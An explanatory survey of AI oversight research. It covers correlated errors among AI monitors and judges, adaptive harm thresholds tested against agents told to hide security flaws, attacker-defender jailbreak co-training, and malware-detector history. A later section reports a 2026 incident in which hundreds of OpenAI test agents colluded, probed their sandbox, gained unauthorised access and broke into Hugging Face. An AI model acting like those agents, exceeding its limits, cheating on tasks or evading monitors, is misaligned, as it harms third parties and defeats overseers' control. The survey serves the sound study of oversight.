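More accurate monitors miss fewer cases, but the cases they do miss may overlap more. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. After adjusting for agreement expected by chance, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

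Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

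Similar mistakes also distort the scores that one model gives another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model will mark it as correct. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

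Better monitors can miss fewer cases together even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both will miss the same 8.8% of cases. If better models cut each monitor's error rate to 5% but raise the correlation to 0.6, that overlap falls to 3.1%. However, the second monitor now catches only 38% of the first one's misses, down from 56%. As models improve, an additional monitor may become less useful even while monitoring as a whole gets better.

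The trend may not hold for every task. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways than weaker models' programs. On their scale, where zero means independence, the least correlated pair of models scored 0.8 and included the most accurate model in the study. The most correlated pair of different models scored 2.4, and both models were weak. Kim and Goel studied models that answered multiple-choice questions and are now well behind the frontier, so neither result settles how today's best models compare when they monitor an agent.

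### Nine judges worth about two votes

Adding judges does not help much if they all make roughly the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 examples, Kohli treated the most common answer from 100 people as correct.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

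*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five would have been worth nearly 2, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. On two other language datasets and a test of picking the better of two answers, the nine judges were worth between 2 and 2.5 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

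On one dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best judge. On the other three, the best judge beat the panel by as much as 6.5 percentage points. An overseer can't always know in advance which judge is best, so a panel may still be safer than picking one at random. Methods that gave more weight to better judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to the judges' correlated errors.

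All nine judges agreed on 319 examples, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent, worth between 4 and 5.8 votes. The comparison probably overstates human independence, because the correct answer was whatever most people said, so a mistake shared by most of them would count as correct. Kohli also drew the human answers to each example at random, so the estimate leaves out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across examples.

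The panel's disagreements were informative, however. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. If the overseer had sent all 681 disputed examples to people who always judged correctly, they would have fixed about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. A panel can therefore help identify which examples people should review even when combining its votes adds almost nothing, although in this case they would have had to review two-thirds of the examples.

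### Choosing models by how they write

Which company made a model is a poor guide to how it fails, but other differences may be more useful. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to measure how differently models produce their answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two responses compress much better together than separately, they share a lot of structure. To remove the effects of length and of which characters appeared, they compared the results with those for scrambled versions of the same responses.

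Models that differed more on the compression measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The association was modest but in the same direction on all ten tests. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers controlled for the compression measure.

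They then used the measure to select groups of five models and let each group answer by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 given by other groups of equally accurate models. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. In the remaining cases, no answer had a majority.

The improvement depended on the voting rule. When at least four models had to agree, the selected groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they did answer. Tieman and Markou suggest the benefit was modest partly because the models were fairly similar. If so, selecting from a more varied set of models might produce larger gains.

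This is better evidence for diversity than the comparison of model families, because the selected groups made fewer mistakes at the same accuracy. The method also needs no answer key, and an overseer that already plans to run five models can choose them this way with little extra effort. The result does not show that an overseer with one good monitor should add four more, and the tests used questions with fixed answers, not agents that might be hiding something.

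### When a second monitor is worth its cost

A second monitor costs money to run and raises false alarms of its own. When two monitors make more independent mistakes, they catch more harm together, but their false alarms also overlap less, so the overseer has more harmless cases to investigate. Suppose each monitor flags 5% of harmless cases and the overseer investigates whenever either one raises a flag. The overseer then investigates 9.75% of harmless cases if the false alarms are independent and 8% if their correlation is 0.36.

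How an overseer combines monitors therefore matters. An overseer that investigates every flag is most like the host that survives if any one of its defences works, and it gets the most from a monitor with unusual strengths. Voting produces fewer false alarms, but it can discard a correct warning from the only monitor that noticed the problem. For six of the nine judges in Kohli's panel, removing that judge alone made the majority vote more accurate.

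The evidence mostly favours choosing a more accurate monitor over one from another family. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, also found that skill mattered more than family among 24 monitors. Diversity helps more when the available monitors are about equally good, or when the best one is so accurate that most of the remaining risk comes from shared errors.

Even a crude check can be valuable if it does not use a language model. Suppose a second AI monitor that misses 10% of cases is added to the monitor that misses 5%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.36, together they miss 2.9%. A completely independent check would achieve the same result in place of the second monitor even if it missed 57% of cases. Candidates include programs that search code for known kinds of fault, tests that run the code, and mathematical proofs that it meets its specification. Many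 of these are also cheap to run.

Ghanem argues that such tools can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. A tool that finds memory errors in code won't detect a program that sends data to the wrong person. If the AI monitor already catches nearly all memory errors, the tool adds little, even if it works very differently from the monitor. A proof also doesn't help if the specification is wrong, because the faulty program will satisfy it, so a person still has to decide what the system should do.

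Overseers can test a possible monitor before relying on it. Ghanem proposes comparing how often it misses faults made by the AI system it will check with how often it misses faults from other sources. If it misses 12% of the system's faults and 4% of the others, it is three times as likely to miss the system's faults as other faults, which a general accuracy score would not show. The two sets of faults should be about equally hard to find. Otherwise, the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty rather than weaknesses the monitor shares with the system.

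These experiments all measured correlations on a fixed set of cases. An adversary that adapts will produce more of the cases that get through, just as a virus that could disable CRISPR survived no matter how many bacterial clones the researchers mixed. Two monitors that both miss 2% of today's attacks could both miss most of next year's if attackers find a weakness the monitors share. Overseers therefore have to repeat these measurements as attacks change, and a check with different weaknesses may be more useful than its performance on today's cases suggests.

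## Experiments with overseers that keep learning

An overseer that keeps measuring its monitors will find out when attacks have changed, but it then has to adapt. The quickest way is to move the alarm threshold. Suppose a monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and alerts a person at 70. Lowering the threshold to 50 takes effect at once and catches more harm, but it also causes more false alarms and still misses an attack that scores 5.

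Retraining on new cases changes the scores themselves, so a monitor can learn to catch an attack it used to rate as harmless, provided someone has found and labelled examples of it. *OpenEvoShield* (2026), a defence for groups of AI agents that work together, does this at two speeds, adapting quickly to new attacks but slowly to changes in what counts as normal behaviour. The slower speed is probably wise, because if the definition of normal behaviour changed quickly, an attacker could gradually shift it until it included the attack.

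In co-training, an attacking model and a defending model train together, so that each adapts to the other. The attacking model keeps supplying new cases, so the defender doesn't have to wait for real attacks. However, the defender learns only about the attacks that this opponent finds.

### A threshold that moves with experience

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a threshold that adjusts itself. At each decision, a strong AI agent offers several possible actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A panel of weaker models also scores the actions, and the system adds up how far the panel's scores for each action differ from its scores for the default. Call this total the panel's concern. An action can beat the default only if

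(extra usefulness compared with the default) / (panel's concern) > λ

so λ acts as a threshold. After each decision, the system finds out whether the action did harm and adjusts the threshold:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here harm is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the rate of harm the overseer accepts, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 10% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, so λ holds steady only when one action in ten is harmful.

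This rule comes with a guarantee. Let λ₀ be the starting threshold and λ̄ a threshold high enough that the system always chooses the default. Over *n* decisions, the average rate of harm is then at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / *n*

The second term shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the situations, but it assumes that the default never does harm and that the panel always scores other actions at least slightly differently from the default. It doesn't assume that the panel has good judgment, since a poor panel only makes the system fall back on the default more often.

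In one test, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model reviewed each patch in ten calls, with access to only four other project files per call. With a 10% target, the system accepted a sabotaged patch for 9.7% of the problems, compared with 55% when it always accepted the most thorough patch. In a text-based adventure game where players face moral choices, the violation rate was 10.9% with the same target, compared with 21.5% without oversight. In a second game, the rate was 8.2%.

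Limiting harm in the software test greatly reduced the number of problems solved. The system solved 15.3%, compared with 29% when it always took the thorough patch and 12% when it always took the default, a quick and minimal patch. An overseer that ignored the panel and took the thorough patch for a random 18% of problems would have accepted about as many sabotaged patches and solved about 15%. The feedback rule kept harm on target, but the reviewers' opinions added almost nothing. In a repeat with other models, a single reviewer was enough to hold harm to 12.2%, which also suggests that feedback was mainly responsible for limiting harm.

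However, the rule adapts quickly. Overman and Bayati raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% for 100 problems and then lowered it again. With a 10% target, the rate of harm stayed between 10.2% and 12%. They compared this with a majority vote whose threshold was refitted to all past data at every step. The vote's rate of harm rose from 12.5% to 15.5% during the surge and was still 14.2% afterwards. The gap was wider with a 5% target, where the rate during the surge was 18.2% for the vote and 6.1% for the feedback rule. Part of the difference may come from the voting itself, but a threshold fitted to all past data is bound to react more slowly as the data accumulate.

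The sabotaging agent never learned from its failures, so the experiment tested the overseer against changing risk rather than an adapting opponent. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that a method for controlling a long-run average isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. An overseer can't wait for a few catastrophes to happen before raising its threshold.

### Late and wrong labels

Under the basic rule, the overseer learns the outcome of each action immediately, but real overseers may not discover a hidden flaw for months. Overman and Bayati show that if every label arrives at most *D* decisions late, the guarantee weakens by *D*/*n*. This loss is negligible only in the very long run, when *n* is much larger than *D*. The table uses the rule above with a 10% target, a starting threshold of 0 and a λ̄ of 1.35.

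| Decisions so far | Highest possible average harm, immediate labels | Highest possible average harm, labels 50 decisions late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 15.5% | 65.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 15.6% |
| 10,000 | 10.1% | 10.6% |

With late labels, the overseer needs about ten times as many decisions to get the same assurance, although the learning rule hasn't changed.

Suppose the agent has a tempting harmful action available at every decision, and that only a threshold of 1.35 or more stops it. The system stops the agent after five harmful actions if labels arrive immediately, but after 55 in a row if they arrive 50 decisions late. In the delayed case, labels for those 55 actions keep arriving after the agent has stopped and push the threshold up to nearly 15, so the system then accepts only the default for about 500 decisions. Harm averages just under 10% over the whole period, as intended,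 but the system is far too lax at first and then far too strict.

Delay has a similar effect on retraining. Suppose attackers switch to a new method every ten days, and a monitor catches a method only after retraining on labelled examples of it. If labels take one day and retraining takes five, the monitor misses attacks for six days out of every ten. A monitor that retrains in one day but waits eight days for labels misses them for nine. Instant retraining would only reduce that to eight. If labels took more than ten days, the monitor would be trained only on methods that attackers had already abandoned.

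Random labeling errors that are as likely to exaggerate harm as to understate it tend to cancel out, but consistent errors can do lasting damage. If the labels miss half of all harmful actions, the rule holds the recorded rate of harm at 10% while the true rate settles at around 20%. An adversary gains even more by learning to hide harm from whoever supplies the labels, because every action then counts as harmless and the threshold falls by 0.03 each time.

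### Training against an opponent that learns

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender responds to it. A separate model judges the result. The defender scores well for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so it can't win by refusing everything.

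The researchers justify the method with a proof about equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. If any request could still draw a harmful answer, the attacker would do best to send it every time, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything. So at equilibrium, no request draws an answer that the judging model rates as harmful. The proof doesn't show that training will reach equilibrium.

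They tried the method on five small open models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of that Llama model with its safety training removed. All five became safer on most measures. For the largest Qwen model, they reported that the method improved safety by a further 17.33% compared with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks.

That figure, which is easy to misread, appears to be the average relative change across 11 measures, since the relative changes calculated from their rounded results average 17.25%. The table shows where the figure comes from.

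| Measure | Fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam | Relative improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers to plain requests, WildGuardTest | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests, WildGuardTest | 12.2% | 8.0% | 34% |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests, WildJailbreak | 50.5% | 37.2% | 26% |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests, HarmBench | 8.4% | 6.4% | 24% |
| Harmful answers to plain requests, HarmBench | 1.1% | 1.0% | 9% |
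| Six other measures | – | – | between −2% and 1% |

More than half of the average comes from the first row, where the failure rate fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Without that row, the average would be 9%. The drop from 50.5% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak is better evidence that a learning opponent helps, because the fixed-attack defender had plenty of room to improve there.

The training records suggest why it helps to train against an opponent that learns. The defender that faced fixed attacks soon became almost perfect against them, and did better in training than the one that faced a learning opponent. But it did worse on most of the tests with disguised requests it hadn't seen, apparently because it had overfit to the attacks it trained on.

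Liu and colleagues also tested three of the co-trained Qwen models against automated attackers from outside the training. The attackers succeeded less often than before in every case, but the most effective one still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time. A defender that had kept up with its training partner therefore remained weak against an unfamiliar attacker.

### When the attacks become too similar

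*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) alternately trained two separate models, an attacker and a defender. The defender was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the attacker was either the same size or twice as large.

| Test | Untrained defender's failures | After training with an equal-sized attacker | After training with a larger attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
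| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The larger attacker produced the safer defender on all four tests, but that defender also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked suspicious. Giving the attacker a head start also seemed to help. When both models began untrained, the defender dominated because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, and the defender ended up less safe on average. The size of the head start's effect is uncertain because results varied widely between runs.

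The defender improved least on DAN, a set of attacks unlike those it had trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker tended to settle on a narrow range of approaches, and two existing techniques for keeping the attacks varied didn't solve the problem. The researchers suggest that this narrow range may have left the defender unprepared for other attacks. They didn't test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

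Liu and colleagues had found the opposite, that attacks were more varied when the defender kept learning. The two results may be compatible. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), attacks narrowed sooner against a defender that never changed, but they eventually narrowed against a changing defender too. Short experiments could therefore miss this later narrowing.

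Co-training is no longer limited to small research models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI now does it at the scale of its largest post-training runs, and that it has used attackers trained this way to help train each new production model since GPT-5.2.

### A growing record of past opponents

A defender that trains only against its latest opponent may forget how to beat earlier ones. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this in Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs fight for control of a simulated computer. In each round, an AI model wrote and altered programs until one did well against the champions of previous rounds, and that program became the next champion.

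The researchers measured a program's generality as the share of human-written programs it could beat or tie. Programs evolved against one fixed opponent beat or tied only 28% of them on average. Generality rose over the rounds when programs had to face a growing list of champions. The researchers singled out one of these programs, which beat 80% of the human-written programs.

Programs sometimes form loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each new champion merely revives an old weakness. There were 77% fewer loops when programs faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest one. This is a reason for overseers to test every new monitor against old attacks as well as recent ones.

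A long record of past champions also dilutes the newest one. With ten champions on the list, the newest makes up only a tenth of the challenge, and that share shrinks as the list grows. The majority vote that Overman and Bayati refitted to all past data had the same problem. An overseer can reduce the problem by keeping every old attack in its tests but giving recent ones more weight in training.

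Kumar and colleagues repeated the process from 96 different starting programs to see whether the lineages would converge. The programs' code remained as varied as before, but their behaviour, measured by their scores against each of the human-written opponents, became slightly more alike. The trend was weak and showed up only when the researchers combined many runs. Programs that behave alike in this sense tend to lose to the same opponents, so training against similar attacks may be another way for separate monitors to acquire shared blind spots.

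This was a limited test of keeping pace, because past champions never changed and each new program could take as long as it needed to beat them.

### Defenders that learn more slowly

Most co-training experiments also give the defender an easy schedule. Liu and colleagues used one model for both roles, so neither side could be more capable than the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues sometimes used a larger attacker, but both sides took equal turns. In both studies, the defender also received a verdict on every attack immediately. An overseer of fast-improving AI systems may not get equal turns or immediate verdicts.

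*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports a rare exception, in which the attacker trained twice for every time the defender did. The attacker's two sessions contained up to 128 training steps in total, while the defender's single session contained about 12. In three runs, the median share of attacks that beat the current defender rose from about 4% at the start to 40% at the end, even though the defender was learning throughout.

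Tava then compared three versions of the contest, with one run of each.

| Version | Attacks that beat the current defender, last four attacker sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker trains twice as often as the defender | 57–65% |
| Defender never trains | 51–67% |
| As in the first row, but the attacker learns at half the rate | 25–35% |

The first two rows show no benefit from training the defender, but the attackers in those rows were not equally strong by the end. Against the original, untrained defender, the attacker that had faced a learning opponent won 84% of the time, and the other won 67%. The trained defender was therefore probably stopping many attacks that would have beaten the untrained one. But its failure rate still rose, unlike that of the ordinary roundworms that coevolved with a bacterium.

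Slowing the attacker roughly halved the defender's failure rate, but it may only have delayed the failures, as in the earlier pace example. The failure rate was 25–35% at the end of the slow run, close to the 16–34% seen about halfway through the full-speed run. If the failures were only delayed, the slower attacker was on much the same path as the full-speed one, even though the defender had trained about twice as often by the time the attacker reached that point.

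Each version was run only once, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, and even the comparison of halfway points is rough. Tava also cautions that the defender's training sessions were small, so the results don't show what more extensive training could have done. A more direct test would keep the attacker the same, give the defender two, four or eight times as many training steps, and repeat each version with late labels. That would show how much faster a defender has to learn to make up for getting labels late.

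## Records of deployed detectors, patches and audits

Antivirus companies have dealt with late labels and adapting opponents since the 1980s. Their products have to tell malware (software written to do harm) from ordinary programs, while malware writers keep changing their code to avoid detection. The record of this contest is much longer than that of AI monitoring.

### How malware detectors age

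Many detectors learn from programs that people have labelled as malware or harmless. Researchers often test such a detector by shuffling a collection of programs, training it on most of them and testing it on the rest. If the collection runs from 2020 to 2023, the detector may be trained on malware from 2023 and then tested on a sample from 2021. In real use, it can be trained only on programs that already exist, and must then classify new ones. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, so a shuffled test mostly shows how well the detector recognises variants of malware it was trained on.

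Test collections also tend to contain too much malware. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary apps. If half the apps in the test are malware, 98% of its alarms are correct. If only one app in ten is malware, the figure drops to 83%.

In 2019 Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues published TESSERACT, a method for testing detectors without these two errors. Earlier studies had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 out of 1. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The team retested three published detectors on about 129,000 Android apps from a three-year period, using only training apps older than every test app and a realistic share of malware. The detectors did worse than the published scores suggested, and their accuracy declined over time.

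In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner found that a detector trained on one year of apps scored 0.99 at first and 0.76 after six months. Ordinary apps change too, so a detector would lose some accuracy even if nobody tried to evade it. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of more than a million Android apps, extends the record to 2025, and standard detectors still get worse with time.

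Regular retraining recovers much of the loss. Chen and colleagues used the detector to pick out new apps whose classification was uncertain, added the correct labels, and retrained it. Their method missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method, and wrongly flagged 0.48% of ordinary apps instead of 0.86%. The experiment used existing labels in place of human analysts, so the labels arrived promptly and cost nothing. A company that had to wait for its analysts would probably do worse.

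### Early computer immune systems

Some researchers hoped to do without labelled malware by copying the immune system. In 1994 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues, including the theoretical immunologist Alan Perelson, proposed a detector modelled on the thymus. Their program generated random strings of data, discarded any that matched the files it was protecting, and kept the rest as detectors. A later match meant that the files had changed, perhaps because of a virus.

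The discarding step can be expensive. Let *p* be the chance that a random detector matches a random string, *N* the number of strings to protect, and *q* the acceptable chance of missing an altered string. The program then has to generate about

−ln(*q*) / (*p* × (1 − *p*)^*N*)

candidates. With *p* at 1% and *q* at 10%, protecting 100 strings takes about 630 candidates, and protecting 1,000 takes about 5.3 million. Real files are repetitive, which helps, and later researchers found ways to get the same result without generating candidates one by one.

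Deciding what counts as normal proved harder. The thymus can test T cells against the body's own proteins because those proteins hardly change during life, but what is normal for a computer changes whenever its owner installs a program or an update. In 1996 Forrest and colleagues tried to describe a program's normal behaviour by the short sequences of requests it makes to the operating system. Six years later, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker who knew how a monitor based on these sequences worked could disguise an attack as a normal sequence.

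False alarms are also a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. If it catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of normal events, it raises about ten correct alarms a day and 10,000 false ones.

IBM's digital immune system, which Jeffrey Kephart and colleagues developed in the 1990s, copied a different feature of immunity. When a customer's computer found a suspicious file, it sent a copy to a central laboratory. Machines there let the virus infect decoy programs, determined how to recognise it, checked the result against a large collection of legitimate software, and sent the cure to other customers. IBM transferred its antivirus business to Symantec in 1998. Central analysis and rapid updates are now standard in antivirus products, while random detectors never became common.

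Rapid updates can do great damage if the check for false alarms fails. Unlike an autoimmune disease, which harms one animal at a time, a defence that updates millions of machines together can harm all of them at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its detection software. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate.

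### Finding flaws and fixing them

A patch removes the flaw that an attack depends on, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, tracks how soon attackers exploit a flaw relative to the release of its patch. The average time fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that owners took a median of 32 days to patch the flaws it studied in devices that connect company networks to the internet, and fully fixed only 54% of them.

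AI has made it much faster to write a patch. In 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, in an average of 45 minutes. These figures cover different years and kinds of software, but the gaps between them are large enough that installation is clearly the slowest step. Using AI to find more flaws could make matters worse for a while, because attackers can use a published patch to learn where to look on machines that don't have it yet.

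In a 2026 case where AI agents were the attackers, the slowest step was instead discovery. On 26 June, agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access to one of its internal services, and staff didn't discover this until 5 July, nine days later. OpenAI's technical report shows that a repaired version was running about five and a half hours after staff opened a security incident, so discovery took about 40 times as long as repair. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet through a different flaw. The repair had kept them off the internet for less than two days.

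### The Hugging Face incident

The agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat.

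*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. There were several chances to intervene. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the review.

| Date (2026) | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
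| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed a service outage | Staff repaired the service, and tests resumed two days later |
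| By 16 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection flagged the intrusion | Hugging Face closed the way in and announced the incident |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The late-May observation comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert came two weeks before the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems, and 23 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and on 29 July it shut down one remaining related version.

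Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. In June the detector worked, and staff investigated and found the right cause. They still decided that the test could continue, so a more sensitive detector would not have changed the decision.

Hugging Face also had trouble acting on its security signals. The agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems, according to the company's timeline, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several layers of security gave signals, but nobody raised the severity of the alerts or connected them during the attack. Its daily counts show that about two-thirds of the 17,600 recovered actions occurred on Saturday and Sunday,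 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents sped up the investigation by analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the usual days. The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. These false alarms from another company's safeguards delayed Hugging Face's work during an emergency.

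OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Before the incident, it had used them mainly on internal coding work and much less on research like this. It reports that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably true, but OpenAI had already studied this attack, so the test has the same weakness as a shuffled malware test. The system's performance on an unfamiliar kind of incident would be better evidence.

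The new rules for responding may help more than the new monitors. When an alert is in the most severe category, staff now have 30 minutes to prove it false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, that uncertainty would be a reason to stop it if the alert was rated severe enough. Staff will also stop more harmless experiments as a result.

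### Why so many agents went along

Tieman and Markou report that refusals were rare among the agents involved, and they cite the incident as a reason not to judge independence by counting agents. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack to a person, the chance of at least one report would be 99.9%. But if the decision depends on a tendency they all share, 700 agents may be no more likely than one to report it.

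The agents had much in common. They ran on two models, one of which was behind most of the attack, and they faced the same kind of pressure. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway.

These agents could also influence one another, unlike the judges and monitors in experiments on error correlation. OpenAI describes one that hesitated over running unauthorised code until another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. We can't tell from the incident how much of the agents' shared behaviour came from similar training and how much from the messages they sent each other. A mix of different models might have included more that refused, but it might also have given in to the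 same persuasion.

OpenAI's agents ran in separate test environments that all had access to the same internal service, so a flaw in that service undermined the separation between the environments. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on each other.

### New audits of old models

After the incident, OpenAI used its latest methods to review the recorded reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that some of this behaviour had earned rewards. It also found that agents had first written a file to the internal service on 20 April, more than a month before the earliest human observation in the table.

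Anthropic's model cards, which report on its models' abilities and risks, include scores for misaligned behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The scores come from Petri, a toolkit that has AI models test and judge other models. For newer cards, Anthropic uses newer versions of the audit and rescores some older models. EleutherAI compared individual models' scores across cards and found that they tended to get worse, although the models themselves had not changed.

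The scores may have risen because the earlier audits missed misbehaviour, because the newer audits are harsher (the AI judge changed with every card), or because the newer audits put models in situations where misbehaviour is more likely. The size of the rise is also uncertain, since EleutherAI read the scores off bar charts with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the scores are not rates of misbehaviour. Nobody can work out from these numbers what share of misbehaviour the first audits missed.

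The finding shows that it's a mistake to compare scores from different cards. Suppose an old model scored 1.6 when it came out and scores 2.0 on today's audit, while a new model scores 1.6 today. Comparing their release scores would suggest no progress. On today's audit, however, the new model is 0.6 points above the minimum of 1 and the old one is 1.0 points above it, so the distance has shrunk by 40%. Comparisons within single cards do show progress. Across five recent cards, EleutherAI estimates that the distance above the minimum halved about every four months.

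Records from deployed monitors are similarly ambiguous. EleutherAI cites OpenAI figures in which monitors found deception in about 4.8% of production traffic for o3 and 1.6% for the later GPT-5.2. Weaker monitoring could explain the whole drop only if the monitors had lost two-thirds of their ability to detect deception, which seems unlikely, but a smaller loss could explain part of it.

Repeated audits of one model could help settle such questions. Suppose successive audits, each better than the last, find misbehaviour in 2%, 3%, 3.6%, 3.9% and 4% of the same model's tasks. The results seem to be levelling off at about 4%, which would mean that the first audit caught about half. EleutherAI recommends preserving old models, the tools that tested them and the settings in which they worked. The settings are the hardest to preserve, because agents often search the web and it is difficult to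 recreate the web as it was a year ago.

This method is slow, and developers may replace the model several times before the results level off. EleutherAI suggests that developers could use older, better-understood models to build new ones, which would allow time for evidence to accumulate. Results can also level off because auditors have stopped improving, or because every audit misses the same problems.

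### Failures that nobody recorded

An attack that nobody notices never enters the record. EleutherAI cites cybersecurity figures in which the typical time to detect an intrusion fell from about 205 days to 11, while the share that organisations detected for themselves stayed near 43% for a decade. Some of the fall in detection time is probably a real improvement, but better hiding can also lower the figure. If five intrusions take 5, 10, 15, 200 and 300 days to find, the median is 15 days. If the last two attackers hide better and nobody ever finds them, the median drops to 10.

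Malware researchers have tried to recover some of the missing cases. *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of more than 3.2 million files, includes malicious files that a set of antivirus products failed to detect at first. These files make the test harder and more realistic, but somebody eventually identified each of them as malicious.

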